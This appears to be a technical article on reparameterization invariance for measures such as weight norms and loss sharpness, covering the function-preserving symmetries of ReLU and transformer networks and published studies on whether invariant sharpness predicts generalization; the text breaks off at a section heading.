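# Reparameterization invariance as a requirement for measures used in AI safety analysis

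## Different parameters, same function: what invariance asks of a measure

A measure on a neural network is reparameterization invariant if its value stays the same under every change to the network's parameters that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This matters in AI safety because much of the field's evidence comes from inside models. Researchers compute the size of a weight, the steepness of the loss around a trained solution or the similarity of two internal vectors, and use the result to argue about behaviour, for example that a few neurons are responsible for a model's refusals or that further training would easily undo those refusals. If two models give identical outputs on every input but have different values of a measure, the measure depends on something other than behaviour.

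### One function, many parameter settings

A neural network passes an input, written as a list of numbers, through a series of layers to produce an output. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, often adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron, or unit, and the number there is its activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones.

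The smallest useful example has a single neuron:

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)

With w₁ = w₂ = 1 the network computes ReLU(x). Now take w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The first weight multiplies the input by ten and the second divides the result by ten. The ReLU in between does not interfere, because ReLU(10x) = 10 · ReLU(x). So the network computes ReLU(x) again, and no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell the two settings apart. Many quantities on the inside do differ. (A gradient with respect to a weight is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes.)

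| Quantity, at x = 3 where it depends on x | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient with respect to the input | 1 | 1 |
| Product w₁ · w₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Activation of the hidden neuron | 3 | 30 |
| Gradient with respect to w₁ | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient with respect to w₂ | 3 | 30 |
| w₁ times its own gradient | 3 | 3 |

Every pair (c, 1/c) with c > 0 gives the same function, so the sum of squared weights can take any value from 2 upwards. A negative c gives a different function. For example, the pair (−1, −1) gives −ReLU(−x). In a wider ReLU network, each hidden neuron has its own factor c, which an analyst can choose independently of the others.

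### Orbits, invariance and gauge choices

A *function-preserving transformation* is a change to a network's parameters that leaves its output the same for every input. Applying two transformations of a given kind in succession gives another of that kind, and each has an inverse, so together they form a group, called a *symmetry group* of the architecture. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the condition that outputs stay the same as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every parameter setting θ, every input x and every element g of the group. The *orbit* of a parameter setting is the set of all settings that the group's transformations can produce from it. For the one-neuron network under rescaling, the orbit of (1, 1) is the curve w₁w₂ = 1 with both weights positive.

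A measure is *invariant* under a group if it takes the same value everywhere on each orbit. A claim of invariance must always name the group, because a measure can be invariant under one group and not another. For example, reordering the neurons of a layer does not change the sum of squared weights, but rescaling them changes it a great deal. A *gauge choice* is a stated rule that picks one parameter setting from each orbit, so that different models are measured at comparable settings. The term "gauge" comes from physics, and *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) uses it for a redundant internal description that leaves everything observable unchanged.

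Zhao and colleagues also discuss looser symmetries, which preserve only the loss, or only the outputs on a particular batch of data. The strict definition is the right one for safety purposes, because a transformation that preserves outputs on the test data may change them on other inputs, and those are often the inputs of concern.

A measure must be invariant under a known symmetry group to depend on the function alone, but that invariance is not always enough. The survey by Zhao and colleagues gives a small counterexample. A neuron ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero everywhere at (a, b) = (0, 0) and at (0, −1), but no reordering or rescaling connects them. ReLU networks can contain such hidden symmetries, although for some families of widths a sizeable share of parameter settings has none.

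How much invariance a measure needs depends on the claim it supports. A measure needs invariance if it supports a claim about what a model does on its inputs, but may not if the claim is about what will happen when someone trains the model further. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that standard optimizers depend on the scale of the parameters.

### The exact symmetries of current architectures

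Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each token separately. The table below treats vectors as rows, so a layer computes xW. σ stands for any nonlinear function applied identically to each neuron, and ⊙ for number-by-number multiplication. Any biases transform along with their branch.

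| Part | What it computes | Function-preserving change | What is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of neurons | σ(xW₁)W₂ | W₁P, PᵀW₂ | P: any permutation |
| ReLU rescaling | ReLU(xW₁)W₂ | W₁D, D⁻¹W₂ | D: diagonal, positive |
| SwiGLU, up and down | (SiLU(xW_g) ⊙ xW_u)W_d | W_uD, D⁻¹W_d | D: diagonal, positive |
| Query–key | xW_Q W_Kᵀyᵀ | W_QA, W_KA⁻ᵀ | A: any invertible matrix |
| Query–key with rotary encoding | xW_Q R W_Kᵀyᵀ | W_QA, W_KA⁻ᵀ | A: 2×2 blocks, each a rotation times a scale |
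| Value–output | xW_V W_O | W_VB, B⁻¹W_O | B: any invertible matrix |
| Residual stream, gains folded in | the whole network | W_embed Q, QᵀW_in, W_out Q, QᵀW_head | Q: any orthogonal matrix |
| LoRA factors | W + UV | UG, G⁻¹V | G: any invertible matrix |
| Logits | softmax(xW_head) | W_head + v1ᵀ | v: any vector |

**MLP layers.** Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the network's function as long as the next matrix is reordered to match. The same holds for attention heads. Rescaling can also preserve the function exactly with ReLU, but not with GELU, a smooth alternative, because GELU(cz) is not c · GELU(z). Kim's optimizer paper excludes GELU for this reason.

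SwiGLU, the MLP design of Llama-style models, has three matrices. The block passes the output of the gate matrix through SiLU, another smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies it elementwise by the output of the up-projection, and sends the product through the down-projection. The up-projection enters linearly, so scale can move between it and the down-projection without changing the function. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) describes this rescaling as structurally identical to ReLU rescaling and excludes the gate, because scaling SiLU's input does not scale its output by the same factor. Bento and Seabra show that the surrounding weights cannot compensate for a general rotation of SwiGLU's hidden units, because SiLU acts on each number separately and a rotation mixes them. Individual MLP neurons therefore keep their identity, up to order and scale, unlike the internal dimensions of an attention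 head.

**Attention.** Each head multiplies every token's residual vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. A softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values with those weights and multiplies the total by its output matrix. The query and key matrices therefore affect the result only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, and the value and output matrices only through W_VW_O. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors of either product leaves the function unchanged. For plain attention, these are essentially the only symmetries besides reordering the heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that two attention layers with the same function must be related in these ways if all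 the matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query–key product. Those conditions fail only on a negligible set of parameters.

Two features of recent models shrink the group. One is rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys, two coordinates at a time, by angles that depend on the token's position. This puts a rotation R, set by the distance between the two tokens, between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so A cancels only if it commutes with every such R. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves one rotation and one scale factor for each pair of coordinates. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, report that the number of free dimensions per head falls from d² to d, where d is the head's size. The value–output side has no R between its matrices, so it keeps its full freedom.

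In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the whole group has to share one A and one B. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the freedom that remains when a model has both features. By this count, in a layer with 32 query heads of size 128 that share 8 key heads, the freedom between queries and keys falls from 32 · 128² = 524,288 dimensions to 8 · 128 = 1,024, while 8 · 128² = 131,072 dimensions remain between values and outputs. A measure on a single query or key matrix in a modern model therefore has to be invariant mostly to changes of scale and planar rotations, but a measure on a value or output matrix still has to be invariant to arbitrary mixing.

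Before each attention or MLP layer, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the division commutes with it. The gains don't, because they scale coordinates differently, so they are folded into the next matrix. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) gives the combined step for a key matrix as W_K ← Qᵀdiag(α)W_K, where α holds the gains and Q is the rotation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Croci et al., 2024) had already proved the underlying theorem that if Q rotates the embedding matrix and everything that writes to the stream, and Qᵀ undoes the rotation in everything that reads from it, the network computes the same function.

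Every layer adds to the same stream, so the same Q must apply from the embedding to the output head. With 4,096 coordinates, Q has about 8.4 million degrees of freedom. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. *SliceGPT* absorbs this subtraction into the embedding and output matrices, after which the theorem applies. RMSNorm nearly cancels a rescaling of the stream, but implementations add a small constant before dividing, so this symmetry is only approximate.

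LoRA fine-tunes a model by training relatively few parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product UV of two thin trained matrices, where U has r columns and V has r rows. The model's function depends on U and V only through this product, so replacing U with UG and V with G⁻¹V, for any invertible r × r matrix G, leaves the function unchanged.

The logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next token, and a softmax converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels. Adding the same vector v to every column of the head matrix therefore changes the logits but not the probabilities, so it preserves the function only if "output" means the probabilities. Morrow proves that some bias terms in attention have no effect,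 and the same cancellation explains why. A bias on the keys of plain attention, for example, adds an equal amount to every score for a given query.

Engineers routinely apply these transformations. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) lists compression tools that equalise weight ranges across adjacent layers, shift scale from activations into weights, or rotate the internal representation before deleting parts of it. A downloaded model may well be at a different point of its orbit from where training stopped.

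### Moving along an orbit and changing coordinates

"Reparameterization" has two distinct uses. In the first, the weights move along an orbit, for example from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), and the analyst applies the same formula at both points. Dinh and colleagues used such moves in 2017 to show that the sharpness of a ReLU network's solution can change while its function stays the same.

The other is a change of coordinates, which describes the same network differently, for instance by storing v = w₁/2 in place of w₁. At x = 3 and weights (1, 1), the gradient is 3 with respect to w₁ and 6 with respect to v, although the weights have not changed and no symmetry is involved.

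The two kinds of invariance overlap when the change of coordinates is itself a symmetry. The loss then has the same shape around the old and new points, apart from the stretching that the transformation introduces, and the chain rule gives the same derivatives either way. This is why Kim's gradient paper can describe moves along an orbit as new "parameter coordinates". But most smooth changes of coordinates are not symmetries, so invariance under all of them is a much stricter requirement. For example, the product of w₁ and its gradient is constant along the orbit of the one-neuron network, but if the network stores the cube of w₁ instead, the corresponding product is a third as large.

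Orbit invariance is the reasonable requirement for claims about behaviour, because practitioners have no shared convention for choosing a point on the orbit. They do share one for the coordinates, since the architecture's code fixes how weights are stored.

### A test for any measure

An analyst can check a measure for invariance without proving a theorem. They apply a random element of one of the groups in the table to a copy of a trained model, then run the original and the copy on the same inputs to confirm that the outputs agree to numerical precision. Then they compute the measure on both.

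Kim's gradient paper turns this into a formal audit that records the largest difference in any logit and the share of predictions that flip. The audit rejects the comparison if either is too large, because a difference in the measure could then come from a difference in behaviour. Across 66 audits of attention layers in text classifiers, the largest logit difference was 1.53 × 10⁻⁵ and no prediction flipped. In GPT-2-medium, the largest difference was 6.45 × 10⁻³, and again no prediction flipped. In one layer of GPT-2-large, 0.0492% of next-token predictions flipped. Kim switched off a reduced-precision mode of the graphics processors to get agreement this close.

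The symmetries are exact only in exact arithmetic. Bento and Seabra fine-tuned the small open model Qwen-2.5 0.5B with and without learned rotations. At 16 bits, both versions had a perplexity of 9.56 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). After rounding the weights to 4 bits, perplexity was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without. The evaluation used a single window of 2,048 tokens, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large. Two points on the same orbit no longer compute the same function after coarse rounding, so the test has to run before that step.

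How to compare a measure's values before and after a reparameterization depends on the reparameterization. After a permutation, neuron 5's original score has to be compared with the score at that neuron's new position. After an invertible mixing of LoRA factors, there may be no matching score to compare, because the third column of U, for example, has no counterpart in the new factors. When the logits are shifted, the check has to compare probabilities rather than logits.

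Any report of the result should also state the range of random scales, since a measure like the sum of squared weights can change by any factor if the scales are extreme enough. Kim uses ranges of 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4, and 0.125 to 10. One clear discrepancy shows that a measure is not invariant under the group tested. Agreement on random draws is weaker evidence, and it covers only the groups the analyst tried.

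### Three repairs

If a measure gives different values for two copies of a network that compute the same function, we can repair it by measuring only behaviour, normalising so that the scale cancels, or fixing a gauge. Each repair gives both copies the same value but doesn't guarantee that the value is useful. As Kim also notes, a measure can select the same attention heads for removal in both copies, and removing them can still ruin accuracy.

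*Measuring behaviour only* means replacing a quantity computed from the weights with one computed from the outputs. To judge how much an attention head matters, an analyst can delete its contribution and measure how much the logits change. Two parameter settings on the same orbit will give the same result, provided that the deletion removes the same contribution in both. This method requires another run of the model for each component, and the result covers only the sampled inputs.

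*Normalising* uses the fact that a weight and its gradient scale in opposite directions. In the one-neuron network, the gradient with respect to w₁ drops from 3 to 0.3 as w₁ rises from 1 to 10, so their product stays at 3. Multiplying the norm of a block of weights by the norm of its gradient works the same way and adds almost no computation. The cancellation holds under rescaling but fails under general mixing. For products such as LoRA's UV, Kim derives a score that weights the gradients by the inverses of UᵀU and VVᵀ, and proves that the score is the same for every invertible G. It applies only to the product as a whole, not to individual columns.

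*Fixing a gauge* means moving every model to an agreed point on its orbit before measuring. For two matrices that can trade scale, a convenient choice is the point where their norms are equal. Kim's optimizer paper proves that each such orbit has exactly one of these balanced points. Dividing the first matrix by c and multiplying the second by c gives that point, where c is the square root of the ratio of the first norm to the second. For (10, 0.1), the ratio is 100 and c is 10, so the network returns to (1, 1), as does every other pair (c, 1/c). Any measure then takes a single value for each orbit.

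The answer still depends on the rule, however. Fixing w₁ = 2 instead would give different gradients, and nothing about the function makes either convention preferable. A rule also removes only the freedom it targets. Balancing the norms of a LoRA pair, for example, still allows the factors to differ by any rotation of their shared inner dimension, because such a rotation changes neither norm.

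## The sharpness of ReLU networks

Sharpness is how fast a network's loss rises as its parameters move away from a trained solution, which lies at or near a minimum of the loss. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss climbs quickly. Since the 1990s, many researchers have held that flat minima generalize better, meaning that they have a smaller generalization gap, the difference between the network's error on new data and its error on training data. The usual argument is that near a flat minimum, a few digits per weight are enough to keep the loss low, so the model has a shorter description length (it takes fewer bits to write down) and should overfit less. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) applies the idea to training by looking for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has low loss.

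*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses rescaling to show that the common definitions of flatness cannot explain generalization in ReLU networks.

### Three measures under rescaling

Dinh and colleagues examined three kinds of measure. The first is the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within a small ε of the loss at the minimum. The second uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction, and its trace adds up the curvature over all directions. The third is the largest rise in loss within a ball of radius ε around the minimum, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum.

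Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, first-layer weights θ₁ and second-layer weights θ₂. Rescaling the whole layer by α > 0 preserves the function, so L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = L(θ₁, θ₂). Differentiating both sides with respect to θ₁ brings out a factor α on the left, so the first-layer gradient at the new point is the old one divided by α. The second-layer gradient is the old one multiplied by α. Differentiating again gives

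H(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = D · H(θ₁, θ₂) · D, where D multiplies first-layer entries by 1/α and second-layer entries by α.

The second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of α², those within the second layer grow by α², and the mixed ones don't change. So for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, there are minima that compute the same function but whose Hessians have an arbitrarily large trace and largest eigenvalue. Looking at the whole spectrum doesn't help much, because Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling a deeper network can make about r − n eigenvalues large at once, where r is the number of nonzero eigenvalues and n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

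Rescaling whole layers can sharpen this network without limit but can flatten it only to a limited extent. If a and b are the traces of the two layers' blocks, the trace after rescaling is a/α² + bα², which is never less than 2√(ab).

If the one-neuron network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x) is trained on the single example x = y = 1 with loss ½(f − y)², every positive pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum with zero loss. At each of these minima, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 1. One eigenvalue is zero, because the loss doesn't change along the orbit w₁w₂ = 1, and the other is w₁² + w₂².

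| At the minimum | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal of the Hessian | 1, 1 | 0.01, 100 |
| Largest eigenvalue (and trace) | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst loss within distance 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Largest eigenvalue with each weight's steps scaled to its size | 2 | 2 |

The worst loss jumps because a step of 0.1 can now take w₂ to zero, which makes the network output zero for every input. The general proof likewise shrinks one layer until its norm equals the radius of the ball, so the ball contains a network with a constant output. The worst loss in the ball is then at least that of the best constant prediction.

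The volume measure fails in a different way, because the low-loss region has infinite volume. In the one-neuron network, the loss stays below a small ε as long as w₁w₂ is within √(2ε) of 1. For a given w₁, w₂ can lie in an interval of length 2√(2ε)/w₁. Integrating this length from w₁ = 1 to w₁ = M gives an area of 2√(2ε) · ln M, which grows without bound as M increases.

For larger networks, Dinh and colleagues take a small box of nearly constant loss around the minimum and rescale it. Rescaling multiplies the box's volume by α to the power n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If these numbers differ, some α makes the box arbitrarily large. If they are equal, the box keeps its volume, and repeatedly rescaling it by a large enough factor produces infinitely many boxes that don't overlap. All of them lie in the same connected region, so the region's volume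 is infinite. This volume is invariant under rescaling, but it is useless for comparing minima because it is infinite for every minimum at which neither layer is zero.

### Repairs, and which rescalings they survive

The repairs all measure a perturbation relative to the weights it perturbs, but they differ in how finely they do this. A rescaling can use one factor for a whole layer or a separate factor for each hidden neuron. Changing a single weight by itself normally changes the function, so separate factors on single weights are allowed only if they multiply to one along every path from input to output. Factors that meet this condition reduce to one factor per neuron, so a measure that is invariant under every neuron rescaling is also invariant under every allowed rescaling of single weights.

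*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines *adaptive sharpness* as the largest rise in loss over all perturbations ε whose size is at most ρ after each entry of ε is divided by the size of the corresponding weight. A weight of 10 can therefore move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. If rescaling multiplies a weight by some factor, the range of allowed changes to that weight scales by the same factor, so the perturbed networks at the new point compute the same functions as those at the old one. In the one-neuron network, changing the weights by fractions δ₁ and δ₂ gives the output (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂), which does not depend on the original weights. To second order, measuring changes as fractions amounts to multiplying each row and column of the Hessian by the corresponding weight. The result is a matrix of ones at both settings, with largest eigenvalue 2.

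Two details weaken this invariance in practice. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant η to each weight's size for numerical stability. With η = 0.01, the two values of 2 become 2.04 and 2.21. They also offer a version for convolutional networks that scales the steps by the norm of a whole filter, the set of weights that produces one output channel. By its definition, this version is invariant to rescaling of whole layers but not of a single channel between two convolutional layers. If that channel grows tenfold, the slice of each next-layer filter applied to it shrinks tenfold while the rest of the filter stays the same, and a single norm cannot scale the steps correctly for both parts.

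*Normalized Flat Minima* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2019) derives its measures from a bound on generalization error. Adding random noise of variance σ² to a layer W raises the loss by about Hσ², where H is the trace of the layer's Hessian block. The bound also has a term for the information in the weights, which is proportional to ‖W‖²/σ² and so shrinks as the noise grows. Choosing the σ that minimizes the bound leaves a quantity proportional to √(‖W‖² · H), and the sum of this over layers is *matrix-normalized sharpness*. Rescaling a whole layer by α multiplies ‖W‖² by α² and divides H by α², so the product does not change. Rescaling single neurons can still change it. The paper's finer measure, *normalized sharpness*, gives each row and each column of the matrix its own noise level and minimizes over all of them, so it stays the same even when every neuron is rescaled by a different factor.

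*Relative flatness* comes from another direction. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the fact that a layer w acting on slightly distorted features φ + Aφ gives the same result as the perturbed layer w + wA acting on φ. Robustness to small distortions of the features is therefore robustness to weight changes in proportion to w. Averaging over distortions leads to

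κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · Tr(H_st), summed over all pairs of rows s and t,

where row s holds the weights into neuron s of the layer and H_st holds the second derivatives for rows s and t. The measure covers one chosen layer. It survives rescaling of whole layers and of single neurons, except for the neurons that feed the chosen layer. Take an output neuron with weights (1, 1) on two hidden neurons that both have activation 1, again with squared loss and a perfect fit. Then κ = 2 · 2 = 4. If the first hidden neuron grows tenfold, the weights become (0.1, 1), the activations (10, 1), and κ = 1.01 · 101 = 102.01. Petzka and colleagues close the gap by first rescaling each of these neurons by the spread of its activation over the training data, which is a gauge choice.

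| Measure | One factor per layer | One factor per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, trace, worst loss in a ball | no | no |
| Matrix-normalized sharpness (Tsuzuku and colleagues) | yes | no |
| Normalized sharpness (Tsuzuku and colleagues) | yes | yes |
| Relative flatness (Petzka and colleagues) | yes | except neurons feeding the layer |
| Relative flatness after dividing by the spread | yes | yes |
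| Adaptive sharpness by filter (Kwon and colleagues) | yes | not between convolutional layers |
| Adaptive sharpness by weight, η = 0 (Kwon and colleagues) | yes | yes |

A measure can be invariant to every rescaling and still change under other transformations that preserve the function. Tsuzuku and colleagues consider a network that adds two parallel ReLU branches. ReLU(0.5x) + ReLU(0.5x) and ReLU(0.9x) + ReLU(0.1x) are the same function, but no rescaling turns one into the other. With squared loss at x = y = 1, the weight-by-weight version of adaptive sharpness, taken as an eigenvalue, rises from 0.5 to 0.82 because it is the sum of the squared weights. Matrix-normalized sharpness is the sum of the weights themselves, so it stays at 1, even though it is not invariant to rescaling single neurons.

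Computing normalized sharpness also requires solving an optimization problem for every layer. Petzka and colleagues object that this can be numerically unstable, and that the fix Tsuzuku and colleagues propose removes the invariance.

### Who chooses the metric?

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) reply in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that flatness is invariant if the analyst keeps track of the metric. A metric is a positive-definite matrix G at each point of parameter space that determines the length of a small step. By default G is the identity, so every weight counts equally, and analysts usually leave it implicit.

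Their example uses the loss L = Σθᵢ², whose Hessian H is 2 times the identity. Storing ψ = 3θ instead of θ leaves the model unchanged but makes the Hessian 2/9 times the identity. It also changes the metric G from the identity to 1/9 times the identity, so G⁻¹H is 2 times the identity in both cases. In general, for any metric G and a change of coordinates with Jacobian J, G⁻¹H becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant.

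That answers the problem for changes of coordinates, but the ReLU rescaling is a symmetry, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are points in the same coordinates, and the identity is a legitimate metric at each. With that metric, the largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹H is still 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). An analyst could instead carry the identity metric from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), where it becomes diag(0.01, 100), and get 2 at both points. But carrying the identity metric from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) gives 100.01 at both, and an analyst can't tell from a downloaded model which point to start from.

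This problem can be solved by defining the metric with a formula that changes correctly under rescaling. One such formula is G = diag(1/w₁², 1/w₂²), which gives a sharpness of 2 at both points and is equivalent to the second-order form of adaptive sharpness. But other formulas also change correctly, and they can compare networks differently. If the training target is a > 0 instead of 1, so that w₁w₂ = a at the minimum, the metric above gives a sharpness of 2a², and networks that fit larger targets count as sharper. Multiplying the metric by (w₁w₂)² gives a sharpness of 2 for every a. Both measures of sharpness are invariant under rescaling, so invariance gives no reason to prefer either.

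A popular candidate for the metric is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small step in the parameters changes the model's predicted probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses it and builds on Kristiadi and colleagues' geometry. Kristiadi and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the Fisher matrix. It is singular for networks with more parameters than the data can determine, so it isn't a proper metric, and they argue that its invariance shouldn't decide the choice of metric.

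With squared loss, unit noise and a perfect fit to the training data, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix computed on the same data. Normalizing the Hessian by the Fisher matrix, in the directions where this is possible, therefore gives 1 for every such network, so the measure can't be used to rank them. The usual way to fix a singular matrix is to add a constant to its diagonal, but using the same constant at every point makes the measure depend on scale again. With a constant of 1, the one-neuron network scores 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1).

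Kristiadi and colleagues note that in practice the choice of optimizer implies a metric. Plain gradient descent implies the identity, and Adam, which is used to train most large models, implies a metric built from squared gradients. Under these metrics, Adam's minima are much sharper than those of stochastic gradient descent. This convention may be sensible for studying training, but it makes sharpness depend on the network and the method that trained it, not only on the function the network computes.

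### What the rescaling argument proves

Two parameter settings that compute the same function have the same generalization gap, but their sharpness can differ by any factor. Raw sharpness therefore cannot determine generalization, and a sharp minimum is not by itself evidence of a poor model. The claim that very flat minima generalize well is harder to refute by rescaling, because rescaling cannot lower the trace below a floor. But the normalization layers in many networks remove this floor. Weight normalization, for example, stores a weight vector as a length s and a direction v/‖v‖, so the length of v does not affect the output. Dinh and colleagues point out that making v longer flattens the loss with respect to v without limit.

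The argument is compatible with a correlation between sharpness and generalization in trained networks. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks that generalize well tend to be flatter. Their construction proves that these networks have sharp counterparts that compute the same functions, but it doesn't show how often training finds them.

Experiments on small image classifiers suggest that raw sharpness goes wrong mainly when something in the comparison changes the scale of the weights. Kwon and colleagues trained networks with different hyperparameters and computed the rank correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap, where 1 means that the two give the same ordering. They also computed it for each hyperparameter separately:

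| What varies | Sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| All four hyperparameters | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout rate | 0.102 | −0.092 |

The overall improvement is large, but in the separate comparisons nearly all of it comes from weight decay, which acts directly on the size of the weights. The raw measure does almost as well for batch size and learning rate, and neither measure is much use for dropout.

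Tsuzuku and colleagues trained networks on data with varying shares of random labels, which a network can only memorize. For a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network, the generalization gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the trace of the Hessian and 0.91 with normalized sharpness. However, they measured normalized sharpness with a different loss function, one that is unaffected by the overall scale of the network's outputs, so normalizing the weights may not explain all of the increase in correlation.

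Petzka and colleagues compared 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, and found that relative flatness had the strongest correlation with the generalization gap. When they rescaled layers by random factors between 5 and 25, the correlation fell sharply for the trace and the weight norm but stayed the same for relative flatness. The Fisher–Rao norm is also invariant, but it had the weakest correlation before the rescaling. Petzka and colleagues identify a further condition, unrelated to scale: small changes in a network's features must not change the correct label. In synthetic data where the classes lay close together, relative flatness did not correlate with generalization.

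Training also partly undoes rescaling. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) rescaled networks during training and found that their flatness soon returned to typical values, which fits with a tendency of training to favour balanced scales. But even without artificial rescaling, flatness correlated much less strongly with generalization in networks trained with Adam, or with a variant of gradient descent designed to find wide valleys, than in networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), which includes relative flatness among its measures, reports that regularized models often end up in sharper minima and can still generalize better.

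Zhang and colleagues instead use the probability that a randomly initialized network computes a given function, or at least gives the same outputs on the training and test inputs. This is again a volume in parameter space, but it is finite because it is weighted by the initialization distribution. It is invariant because it covers every parameter setting that gives those outputs, and it predicted test error more reliably than flatness did. However, researchers still have to choose the distribution, just as they have to choose a metric.

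Researchers disagree about whether a sharpness measure must be invariant under rescaling. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats this invariance as necessary, though not sufficient, for studying the link with generalization. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats it as only desirable, because networks have other redundancies and a scale-invariant measure may still depend on the parameterization. Those redundancies are a good reason to require further invariances, but a poor reason to accept a measure that changes under rescaling. A better defence of raw sharpness is that the networks being compared were trained similarly and so have similar scales, but the weight-decay result shows how easily that condition fails, even within a single set of experiments.

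## Sharpness in transformers: does an invariant measure predict better?

Adaptive sharpness, which is invariant under rescaling, predicts the generalization gap of small image classifiers better than raw sharpness does. It has done much worse in transformers. It may not be invariant enough, because the internal dimensions of attention layers can be mixed as well as rescaled without changing the model's output. Or sharpness may have little to do with how well transformers generalize, in which case a more invariant version won't help.

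### Adaptive sharpness on larger models

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested two hypotheses in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness and test error rise together across models. The weak hypothesis is that the flattest models generalize well, though some sharp ones may too.

They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, and measured every model's sharpness on the same training points. Their main measure was adaptive sharpness, which for the image models allowed each weight to change by up to 0.2% of its size. They used Kendall's rank correlation τ, which scores each pair of models +1 if the sharper one has the higher error and −1 if it has the lower error, then averages over all pairs. A τ of 0.5 means that the sharper model has the higher error in 75% of pairs.

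The first set contained 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Other researchers had trained them from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the models' test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Some of the models were trained with dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly switch off units or layers during training. One version of the measure cleanly separated these models from the rest, but it did not separate models with low test error from those with high test error.

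The next set contained 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. All but the base model had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not identify the models with the lowest ImageNet error, but sharper models consistently did better on altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace this to the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Models fine-tuned with small learning rates keep more of CLIP's original features, which work better on unusual images, and these models also tend to be sharper.

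They also tested 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their error rates were nearly the same on ordinary MNLI test data but ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of tricky sentence pairs. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

These models differ from those in earlier studies in architecture, training set size and how closely they fit the training data. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure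 and −0.36 for another. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68. In both architectures, larger learning rates gave flatter models. Low sharpness is therefore a sign of good generalization only where a large learning rate helps, and flatter models generalize worse where it hurts.

### Confidence and the scale of the logits

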